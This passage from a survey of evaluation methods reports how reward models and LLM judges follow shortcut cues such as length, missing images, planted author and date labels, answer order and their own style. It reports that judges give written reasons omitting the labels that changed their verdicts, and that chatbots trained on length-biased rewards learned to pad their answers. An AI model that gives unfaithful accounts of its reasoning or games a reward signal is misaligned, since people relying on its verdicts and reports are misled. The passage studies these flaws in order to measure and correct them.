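Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did both with reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They built the models on InternVL2-8B and used three preference datasets. They removed only the image, so the models still received the question and both answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each version ranked correctly.

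| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the image only at test time lowered the score by 2.8 points on average, while retraining without it lowered the score by 1.2. The test-time drop reflects how much one particular model relied on the image, plus any confusion caused by the missing input. The smaller drop after retraining shows that the labels in the data can be predicted almost as well from the text alone as from the text and image together. On VLFeedback, the drop was 4.6 points at test time but only 1.7 after retraining, so the test-time ablation alone would have overstated how much the image adds.

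The cue in POVID is fairly easy to identify. Its creators made the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often have nothing to do with the question. A reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Length explains little of the result, since the text-only models lost only a little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the three test sets.

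As with the hypothesis-only baselines, this success doesn't prove the full model uses the same cues, so Li and colleagues also tested the full models on the datasets they had not trained on. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and the POVID model, which had been perfect on its own data, scored as low as 47.8%. Within these new test sets, the full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on pairs the text-only model had ordered incorrectly than on pairs it had ordered correctly. Some of the pairs it got wrong may simply be difficult or mislabelled, which would hurt both models, but a gap this large suggests the two also share cues.

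The text-only model can also help to correct the problem. Li and colleagues trained it alongside the full model and multiplied the full model's loss on each pair by

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

where Lₜ is the text-only model's loss and L is the full model's. A pair with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.25, and a pair with losses of 2.1 and 0.7 gets 0.75, so training concentrates on pairs that text alone cannot settle. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who looked only at the familiar test sets would have rejected the better model.

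A similar experiment would train a text reward model on answers without their questions. It would need no new data, but published examples are hard to find. Without such results, nobody can say how much of the accuracy on a typical chat preference dataset a model could reach from the answers alone.

### Judges that barely use the image

General-purpose LLM judges usually receive no training on the test's own preference data, so researchers remove inputs only at test time. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked several models to choose between two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

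Because guessing already gives 50%, these small drops can be misleading. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this in tests of models that answer questions about images:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

By this measure, GPT-4o keeps 94% of its above-chance accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge but only 71% on VL-RewardBench. The text-only reward model for VLFeedback keeps 95%.

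Zou and colleagues traced much of the judges' behaviour to a preference for the more informative answer, the one with more facts, explanation or context. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People had preferred that answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a rule that always picked it would have agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did as a judge. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the others. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would be about 56%. Length explained only part of this gap, which narrowed from 59.0 points to 44.6 when the two answers were about equally long.

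The judges could often detect the errors they overlooked when comparing answers. In one example, a judge preferred an answer that gave a park a name not shown in the image over an answer that gave no name. When asked directly for the park's name, the same model correctly replied that the image did not show it.

Zou and colleagues then had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into a reference answer, and compare the originals with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% overall, and from 26.3% to 45.3% on the pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer. The image therefore contained information that helped predict the human labels and that GPT-4o had not been using. A tester who saw only the one-point drop might have concluded that the benchmark hardly needed images.

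## Audits that compare evaluator scores with length, fluency and authorship

An audit can use existing scores, so it doesn't require running the evaluator again, as removing part of its input does. The auditor computes a few simple features of each text and checks how closely the scores follow them. For reward models, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses five features: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in an answer, and the share of its words that also appear in the question.

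### Word overlap in summaries and length in dialogue

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, audited evaluators that score a summary or a chatbot's reply without a human-written reference. They asked whether a few shortcut cues could match human scores as closely as the evaluators did.

For summaries, the audit examined faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the summary. It used SummEval's ratings of 16 systems, along with two evaluators, FactCC and DAE, both trained to detect unsupported content. The simple feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. A system that mostly copies will seldom invent facts, so density predicts faithfulness. But density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

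Density correlated with the human ratings as well as DAE did and clearly better than FactCC did. Both evaluators also correlated more strongly with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

That comparison is slightly unfair to the evaluators, because density is an exact count, while human ratings contain mistakes that lower every correlation with them. A more informative measure is how well an evaluator tracks the ratings after accounting for density. If density's own correlation with the ratings is also about 0.38, the formula applied earlier to XCOMET-Ensemble gives DAE a remaining correlation of roughly 0.15, compared with XCOMET-Ensemble's 0.44 after accounting for segment difficulty.

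Durmus and colleagues saw the consequences when they ranked whole systems. They selected systems that wrote mostly in their own words (density below 30) and that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, a group that included the best summarisers of the time. The table gives the percentage of system pairs ranked in the right order.

| | All systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
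| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer model | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Good systems are harder to tell apart, which should bring any evaluator's accuracy closer to 50%. But these evaluators' accuracy fell below 50%, as density's did, so they probably made the same mistakes.

The last row shows the remedy that Durmus and colleagues tried. They gave the network a second output, which predicts density from the network's internal representation of the text, and reversed the learning signal from this output during training. This pushed the network towards representations from which density is hard to recover. The evaluator's correlation with density dropped to 0.28. Although 59.2% is still not much better than guessing, the rise from 27.7% is good evidence that reliance on density had caused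 many of the errors, since the rebuilt FactCC differs only in lacking the second output.

The dialogue results were less uniform. The simple features were length and perplexity, a rough check of fluency that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. On the TopicalChat dataset, a combination of the two agreed with human judgments better than any of the three trained evaluators did. On PersonaChat, the evaluator USL-H agreed best, with a correlation of 0.496, and the combination was close behind. USL-H's scores rose with length on both datasets (correlations of 0.359 and 0.506) but fell with length on a third, DailyDialog (−0.208). A fixed preference for long replies would not produce that reversal, so length may be a proxy for something else that USL-H measures.

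### Later audits of summary evaluators

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), two standard measures of simple overlap did respectably, correlating at 0.14 with human judgments of factuality, compared with 0.20 for FactCC.

More recent evaluators seem to have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict human factuality labels from surface features such as word overlap. They then classed new summaries as easy if the classifier was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong but not very unsure. All six evaluators, including a prompt for GPT-4o mini, did worse on the hard summaries, and the two oldest designs dropped most sharply.

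Some drop was inevitable because the hard group consists of cases where a legitimate clue misleads or the human label is wrong. The differences between evaluators are therefore more informative than their shared decline.

An easily computed feature can also rival an LLM judge when scores are averaged by system. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, scored summaries by how many of the article's distinctive words and phrases they contained, with a penalty for length, and compared each system's average with human ratings of relevance.

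| | SummEval (news) | ArXiv (long papers) | GovReport (long reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted overlap with the article | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1, overlap with a reference | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On the long documents, the judge did no better than counting words. Those two datasets each have only 12 systems and 18 documents, so small gaps mean little. The figures also do not show that the judge relies on overlap. Averaging its scores with ROUGE-1 gave a correlation of 0.90 on ArXiv, higher than either alone, which suggests that the two capture partly different things.

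### How closely reward models follow length

Length attracted attention in 2023, when *Loose lips sink ships* reported a strong correlation between length and reward over 4,000 chatbot answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this correlation on three preference datasets. For each question, they sampled eight answers and correlated reward with length among those eight, so differences between questions did not affect the result. WebGPT contains answers to general questions that people compared, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains better and worse replies that a language model wrote by following different instructions.

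| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The human labels favour longer answers only mildly. The first row corresponds to correlations of about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40 between length and human preference, by the earlier formula linking correlation to pairwise accuracy. The reward models' scores were much more closely related to length than the human preferences were.

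Noise in the labels could explain part of this gap, as with XCOMET-Ensemble and segment difficulty, but on WebGPT it probably doesn't explain all of it. Labels noisy enough to reduce a correlation of 0.72 to 0.18 would limit even a perfect model to about 58% accuracy, and the actual model reached 61.5%. This calculation is approximate because it assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the answers in both samples are similar.

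Singhal and colleagues found a likely cause in how the reward models trained. The models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in pairs they learned to order correctly with high confidence, while the shorter answer was usually preferred in the pairs they got wrong with the most confidence. The models may therefore have learned a stronger preference for length from a small set of easy examples than the data as a whole supports.

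The team then used the reward models to train chatbots, whose answers became longer on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward was not due to length, the team compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. In this comparison, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

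They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards an answer for being close to a target length. A panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting WebGPT chatbot to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The judges may favour long answers, but training on length must also have changed something else about the answers, because the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT chatbot won only 48% of the time, despite averaging 141 tokens to the length-trained chatbot's 118.

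Developers have since tried to remove this preference from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much of it remained in five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On RewardBench 2, a model gets an item right only if it scores the correct answer above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Correlation with length, pooled, RewardBench 2 | Correlation with length, within prompt, AlpacaEval |
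|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.4% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85.4% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 79.8% | 0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.4% | 0.611 | 0.168 |

In the pooled column, the scores of more accurate models correlate less with length. The within-prompt column does not show this pattern, and its values are much smaller. The two columns use different data and different coefficients, but the gap also appears when the data are the same. On the AlpacaEval answers, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when they pooled all prompts and 0.10 within prompts. Some prompts evidently draw answers that are both longer and better rewarded, much as difficult sentences affect the pooled scores of translation metrics.

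A developer who picks the best of several answers to one prompt needs the within-prompt correlation between score and length. Fein and colleagues show that the pooled correlation can mislead. An existing length correction cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.116. However, all the AlpacaEval answers came from one small Llama model, and the correlation could be stronger among answers from different chatbots.

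Length can also affect checklist-based rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which 90.2% of the weight went to items that an answer had to include. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these items, but length did not help with items about things to avoid.

### The same score for different systems

An evaluator may also favour particular authors. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) compare a metric to a measuring stick, whose length should not depend on the object it measures. They tested XCOMET on the Chinese-to-English translations from WMT23. Among translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7, those by Lan-BridgeMT, the system human raters ranked best, averaged an MQM score of −5.2. Those by NLLB-Greedy, ranked worst, averaged −10.2, a difference equal to one major error.

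To measure the effect, they fit a curve f that converts a metric score m into the human score that usually goes with it, using all the systems together. The curve may never fall as m rises. For each system they then calculate

deviation = average of f(m) − average human score.

NLLB-Greedy's converted XCOMET average was −4.578 and its human average was −6.574, so XCOMET overrated it by 1.996 points. XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.820 points. These are the two extremes, and XCOMET's system dependence is the distance between them, 1.996 + 0.820 = 2.816.

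Any evaluator that makes random mistakes will overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones by this measure, so a number above zero does not prove that a metric recognises systems. A mediocre score is more often too low for a strong system's translation than for a weak system's, which usually is mediocre. The best two systems in the data were indeed underrated and the worst four overrated. But random mistakes should mostly cancel out over 1,976 segments per system and leave the order of the averages intact. NLLB-Greedy moved up from 15th to 12th, which points to a systematic error. For example, XCOMET may fail to penalise a type of mistake that this system often makes.

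Reward models can also favor particular chatbots. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each chatbot's average scores with its rating on the voting site Arena. The scores and ratings mostly agreed. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model fine-tuned on preference pairs, which sometimes outscored chatbots that Arena voters rated far above it.

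Zhu and colleagues express the error as a mismatch degree:

mismatch = |w − e| / max(e, 1 − e).

Here e is the win rate that the Arena ratings predict for one chatbot against another, and w is the win rate according to the reward model. If e is 40% and w is 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.60 ≈ 0.63. For the SimPO model against GPT-4o mini, the mismatch was 0.639 for a Skywork reward model, between 0.508 and 0.554 for three others, and 0.162 for the fifth. Because w is calculated by converting score gaps into probabilities, a reward model with small gaps gives win rates near 50% whichever chatbot's answers it scores higher, so the low value is not necessarily a sign of fairness.

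The favouritism extends to small chatbots fine-tuned on preferences, which filled many of the top 60 places when Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection. Style is one plausible reason. In 20,000 comparisons between the SimPO model and GPT-4o mini, the answers that the Skywork model preferred contained 357 emoji, while those it did not prefer contained 150.

As a remedy, they subtracted a constant from the SimPO model's scores so that its win rate matched Arena's, relabelled the comparisons and retrained the reward model on them. Accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and varied styles, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Retraining on the original labels gave only 68.9%. But the constant lowers the score of every SimPO answer, good or bad, and the new labels put more emoji in the rejected answers (313 against 193). The retrained model could therefore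 be biased against emoji instead of towards them.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour a particular language model's style, without using author names. For each of 4,800 answers, they compared its probability under one language model with its median probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads like that model's writing. All five reward models gave such answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Three of the five are not built on Qwen, so a bias towards a reward model's own base model cannot fully explain the result. Most other models' styles mattered less, and the average size of the correlations was about 0.1. The test cannot rule out that Qwen-like answers were better.

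### One system that changes the result

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored long research reports for coverage, relevance and citation quality. Experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons.

The judge's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. Removing one system, the literature assistant Elicit, raised the correlation to 0.70. On comparisons where the experts agreed with each other, removing Elicit raised it from 0.60 to 1.00. The correlation on individual reports was much weaker, at 0.25, or 0.36 where the experts agreed.

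The judge rated Elicit's reports higher than the experts did, which might reflect favouritism. Hwang and colleagues suggest another explanation. They had converted all the reports to a common format so that style would not influence the experts, and this may have spoiled the presentation of Elicit's reports. The conversion may therefore have lowered the measured agreement between the judge and the experts.

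The rise to 0.70 is also less impressive than it looks. Five systems form only ten pairs, so reversing a single pair changes this correlation by 0.2. Hwang and colleagues identified Elicit from disagreements between the judge and the experts, so removing it was bound to raise the correlation. The case is better evidence of how fragile a system-level correlation is than of how good the judge would be without Elicit. The item-level figure is more stable but has a low ceiling, since two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. The judge agreed with an expert on 51.6%.

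### Agreement among judges with a shared cue

Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with several judge models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The system-level correlations stayed between 0.40 and 0.53, and the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92. The result is therefore not a quirk of one model, but the judges could still all be using the same cue. If they all prefer longer answers, for example, they can all pick a long answer that is wrong.

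Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. They built a panel of ten from five small open models with two prompts each and tested it on 1,133 answer pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 4.9 here.

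Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individually they averaged 71%.

Ignoring the dependence between judges' votes on the same pair can create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open judges significantly preferred one side. In one category of RewardBench, the result was significant in 79% of samples when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair counted as one observation. The conclusion changed in about 28% of samples in that category, compared with at most 2% in mathematics.

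The correlation between the judges' errors does not show what the judges have in common, and some of it may come from wrong labels in the test. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that three good judges, who otherwise err independently, each disagree with the labels on 8% of pairs. The wrong labels alone would give their errors a correlation of about 0.43. The same assumption predicts a correlation of about 0.09 between a strong judge and a weak one that is right 66% of the time, and the measured value was 0.07. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the result for the ten open judges. But those judges already disagreed with the labels so often that a few more wrong labels made little difference. Testing this explanation for the strongest judges would require rechecking the pairs that all of them get wrong.

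### When length is part of what people want

A correlation between evaluator scores and length can also reflect real quality, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the correlation between human preference and length should be zero, since users sometimes ask for longer answers.

Attempts to remove the correlation support this caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods, balancing the training data by length and separating a length score from a quality score. Both weakened the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

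Yet at least half of one reward model's correlation with length proved unnecessary for predicting what people preferred. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. They then tried adding pairs in which an answer to the right question counts as better than an answer to a different question. This cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy was 62.5%, slightly above the original 61.5%.

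An audit is more convincing if it compares how a feature relates to the evaluator's scores with how it relates to human labels. The WebGPT reward model followed length more closely than people's choices did. *CHARM* compares reward models with actual votes on the same chatbots, so its comparison already accounts for human taste. But both checks treat the human labels as correct, so if length misleads the annotators, an evaluator misled just as often will pass.

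## Experiments that change a cue and hold the answer fixed

To test whether a cue affects a judge's verdicts, researchers give the judge the same question and the same two answers twice, changing one cue the second time, and count how many verdicts change. Because the answers are identical, differences in quality cannot explain a changed verdict. A correlation between scores and a cue cannot show what an evaluator would have decided without the cue.

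A label is the simplest cue to change. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers in two runs. In one run, labels attribute answer 1 to an expert and answer 2 to an unknown source. In the other, the tester swaps the labels and leaves the answers in place.

| Judge's choices in the two runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 both times | 3 |
| Answer 2 both times | 3 |
| The answer labelled "expert" both times | 3 |
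| The answer labelled "unknown" both times | 1 |

Four of the ten verdicts changed with the labels, so the verdict-shift rate is 40%. The judge chose answer 1 six times when that answer had the expert label and four times when it had the unknown label, a net shift of 20 percentage points towards the expert label. The net shift is smaller than the verdict-shift rate because changes in opposite directions cancel.

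*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) defines the verdict-shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but it reports net shifts. A net shift shows the direction of a preference and the minimum number of verdicts that changed. A judge with a net shift of zero may still have changed many verdicts, half in each direction.

### Planted labels for origin and date

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs each from ELI5 (Reddit users' explanations in reply to questions) and LitBench (short stories). An added sentence attributed each text to a human author, a human expert, an LLM or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. The table gives net shifts in percentage points.

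| Preferred label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The expert label appeared only in a test of GPT-4o on ELI5, where it had an 18-point advantage over "unknown". The dates had the largest effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped.

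Each small shift is weak evidence on its own. If only four verdicts changed and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. But every shift in the table favours the same label across both datasets and both judges, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall order.

The labels also changed how strongly Gemini favoured the first position, an effect that net shifts don't show. Gemini chose the first story in 82% of pairs on average when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but in only about 56% when they were "LLM" and "unknown". The stories were the same, and each average includes both ways of assigning the two labels.

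One could defend the judges on the ELI5 results because the instructions did not tell them to ignore the labels, and someone who cannot check an explanation has some reason to trust it more if it comes from an expert and less if it dates from 1950. This defence is weaker for stories, and it doesn't help a tester who wants a verdict on the text alone.

### What the judges' written reasons leave out

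The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. *The Silent Judge* calculates an acknowledgement rate, the share of reasons that mention the label as grounds for the verdict. The rate was zero for both judges in every test. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on ELI5 changed with the dates, yet its reasons mentioned only qualities such as clarity and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's date results are identical in both papers, so the later study probably reuses them. The table shows net shifts on LitBench, with acknowledgement rates in brackets.

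| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Judges also tended to prefer texts labeled as the work of an older author. For Claude 3 Haiku on LitBench, for example, the label "old" beat "young" by 29 points. Gender labels made little difference, with net shifts between −6 and 4, and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect.

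The paper's title overstates how often the judges leave the cues out of their reasons. On ELI5, the author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and the date in 57%. For Gemma 3, the figures were 58% and 46%. The date still affected the verdicts, with net shifts of 32 points for Qwen3 and 37 for Gemma 3. A mention also doesn't prove that a cue influenced the verdict. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on ELI5, but the net shift was only −3 points.

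A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence about cues, whether or not it mentions them. The test's format may have contributed to this, because the instructions asked for the choice before the reason. A language model produces text in order, so the written reason could not have guided the choice. The MT-Bench instructions ask for the explanation first, and a judge following them might mention labels more often. Even then, a tester would have to swap the label and run the judge again to find out whether the label mattered.

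### Answer order

To test for position bias, the tester swaps the two answers and checks whether the judge still prefers the same one. A contradiction does not prove that the judge favours a position, because a judge that chose at random each time would, on average, contradict itself on half the pairs. Its contradictions would be split evenly between choosing the first position both times and choosing the second both times. To distinguish position bias from guessing, the tester checks whether one kind of contradiction is more common than the other.

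*BayesJudge* (2026) reports a bias toward the second position for three judges on summaries from SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position only once. For GPT-4o mini, the counts were 273 and 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a milder imbalance, with counts of 68 and 38, and far fewer order-dependent verdicts.

Estimates of position bias vary widely. *LLMAdBench* (2026) swapped the order of answers containing advertising and found that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. Even the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts, far more than guessing would produce. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position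 bias of only 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

These studies use different measures, but the choice of pairs probably matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites earlier research in which position bias depended on the gap in quality between the answers, while a difference in length had no significant effect. If so, a test made up of close pairs will find more position bias than one with obvious winners, even with the same judge.

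### Added length without added content

Testing for length requires changing the answer itself, so only the content can stay fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and asked judges to compare them with the originals. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the padded version, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04).

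The study also included pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. The judges chose the complete answer with accuracies from 88% to 100%. Claude's preference for the shorter version in the padding test therefore did not come from a general preference for shorter answers.

Newer judges may show little verbosity bias, at least in one setting. *Reliability without Validity* found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. It used a single set of instructions and one way of measuring differences in length, and it cautions that the result may not hold elsewhere.

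Some reward models now have the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at two to three times their length, keeping the final answer, and then measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
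| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model did much better when the correct solution was long, and the four newer ones did worse, perhaps because efforts to remove the preference for length went too far. Errors introduced by the rewriting could also explain the lower scores. But an adjustment meant to cancel the effect of length raised the Allen AI model from 56.2% to 75.5% on the verbose solutions, which would be very unlikely if the rewriting had made them wrong.

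### Formatting and an authoritative tone

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed five features of answers, one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and tested four reward models and three LLM judges. They also had three people judge each pair of answers, so they could compare the models' preferences with human ones on the same texts.

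Rewriting an answer as a list can also change its wording, so the judge might prefer the rewriter's style rather than the list. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature being tested and then to remove it again, and had the judges compare the two rewrites. Both had passed through the rewriter, so its style should affect them about equally.

The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, which was close to the human rate, and the reward models chose lists about as often as people did. The LLM judges differed more clearly from people on flattery, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

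The jargon pairs come closest to testing authoritative tone. In one example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. The expert and education labels in the Marioriyad studies test authority more directly, and the 74-point shift for Qwen3 is the largest in either paper. None of these experiments isolates confidence, for example by changing only "may help" to "helps".

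### Preference for one's own text

Arena (2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The three main explanations are that a judge recognises and favours its own text, that it favours text resembling what it would write, whoever wrote it, or that its own answers are better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) stresses that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

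Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept each answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The measure of bias is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is 3. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94, and the smaller of two Qwen models had the smallest, 0.32. Good writing alone does not produce a positive bias, because the other judges read the same answer. Nobody has established whose ranking was right, because the comparison with physicians is unfinished.

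The models came in four families of two, which helps to distinguish recognition from familiarity. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, but the two effects can be estimated separately. Let s be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, and t the advantage it gives the answer from the other model in its family, both relative to judges from outside the family. The family result means that (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The bias of 1.22 compares each judge with seven others, one of which belongs to its family, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2. Judges favoured the other family member's answers almost as much as their own, which fits familiarity or shared standards better than recognition of their own work.

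Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, likewise found that judges favour student models related to them. But DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared judges with a control judge on feedback for dental hygiene students, and no judge met their criterion for favouring its own model family. Their study was preliminary and included only two student models.

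#### When the judge's own answer is better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers. In MATH500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer, so much of its preference for itself was justified.

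When the same model had answered incorrectly, it still chose its own answer in 86% of pairs on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Bias could explain this, but a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and might have accepted anyone's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, provide the control that separates these possibilities. They take a question that the judge answered incorrectly and a reference model answered correctly. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the correct one. It then compares another model's wrong answer with the same correct one. The self-preference effect is

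probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing the other model's wrong answer.

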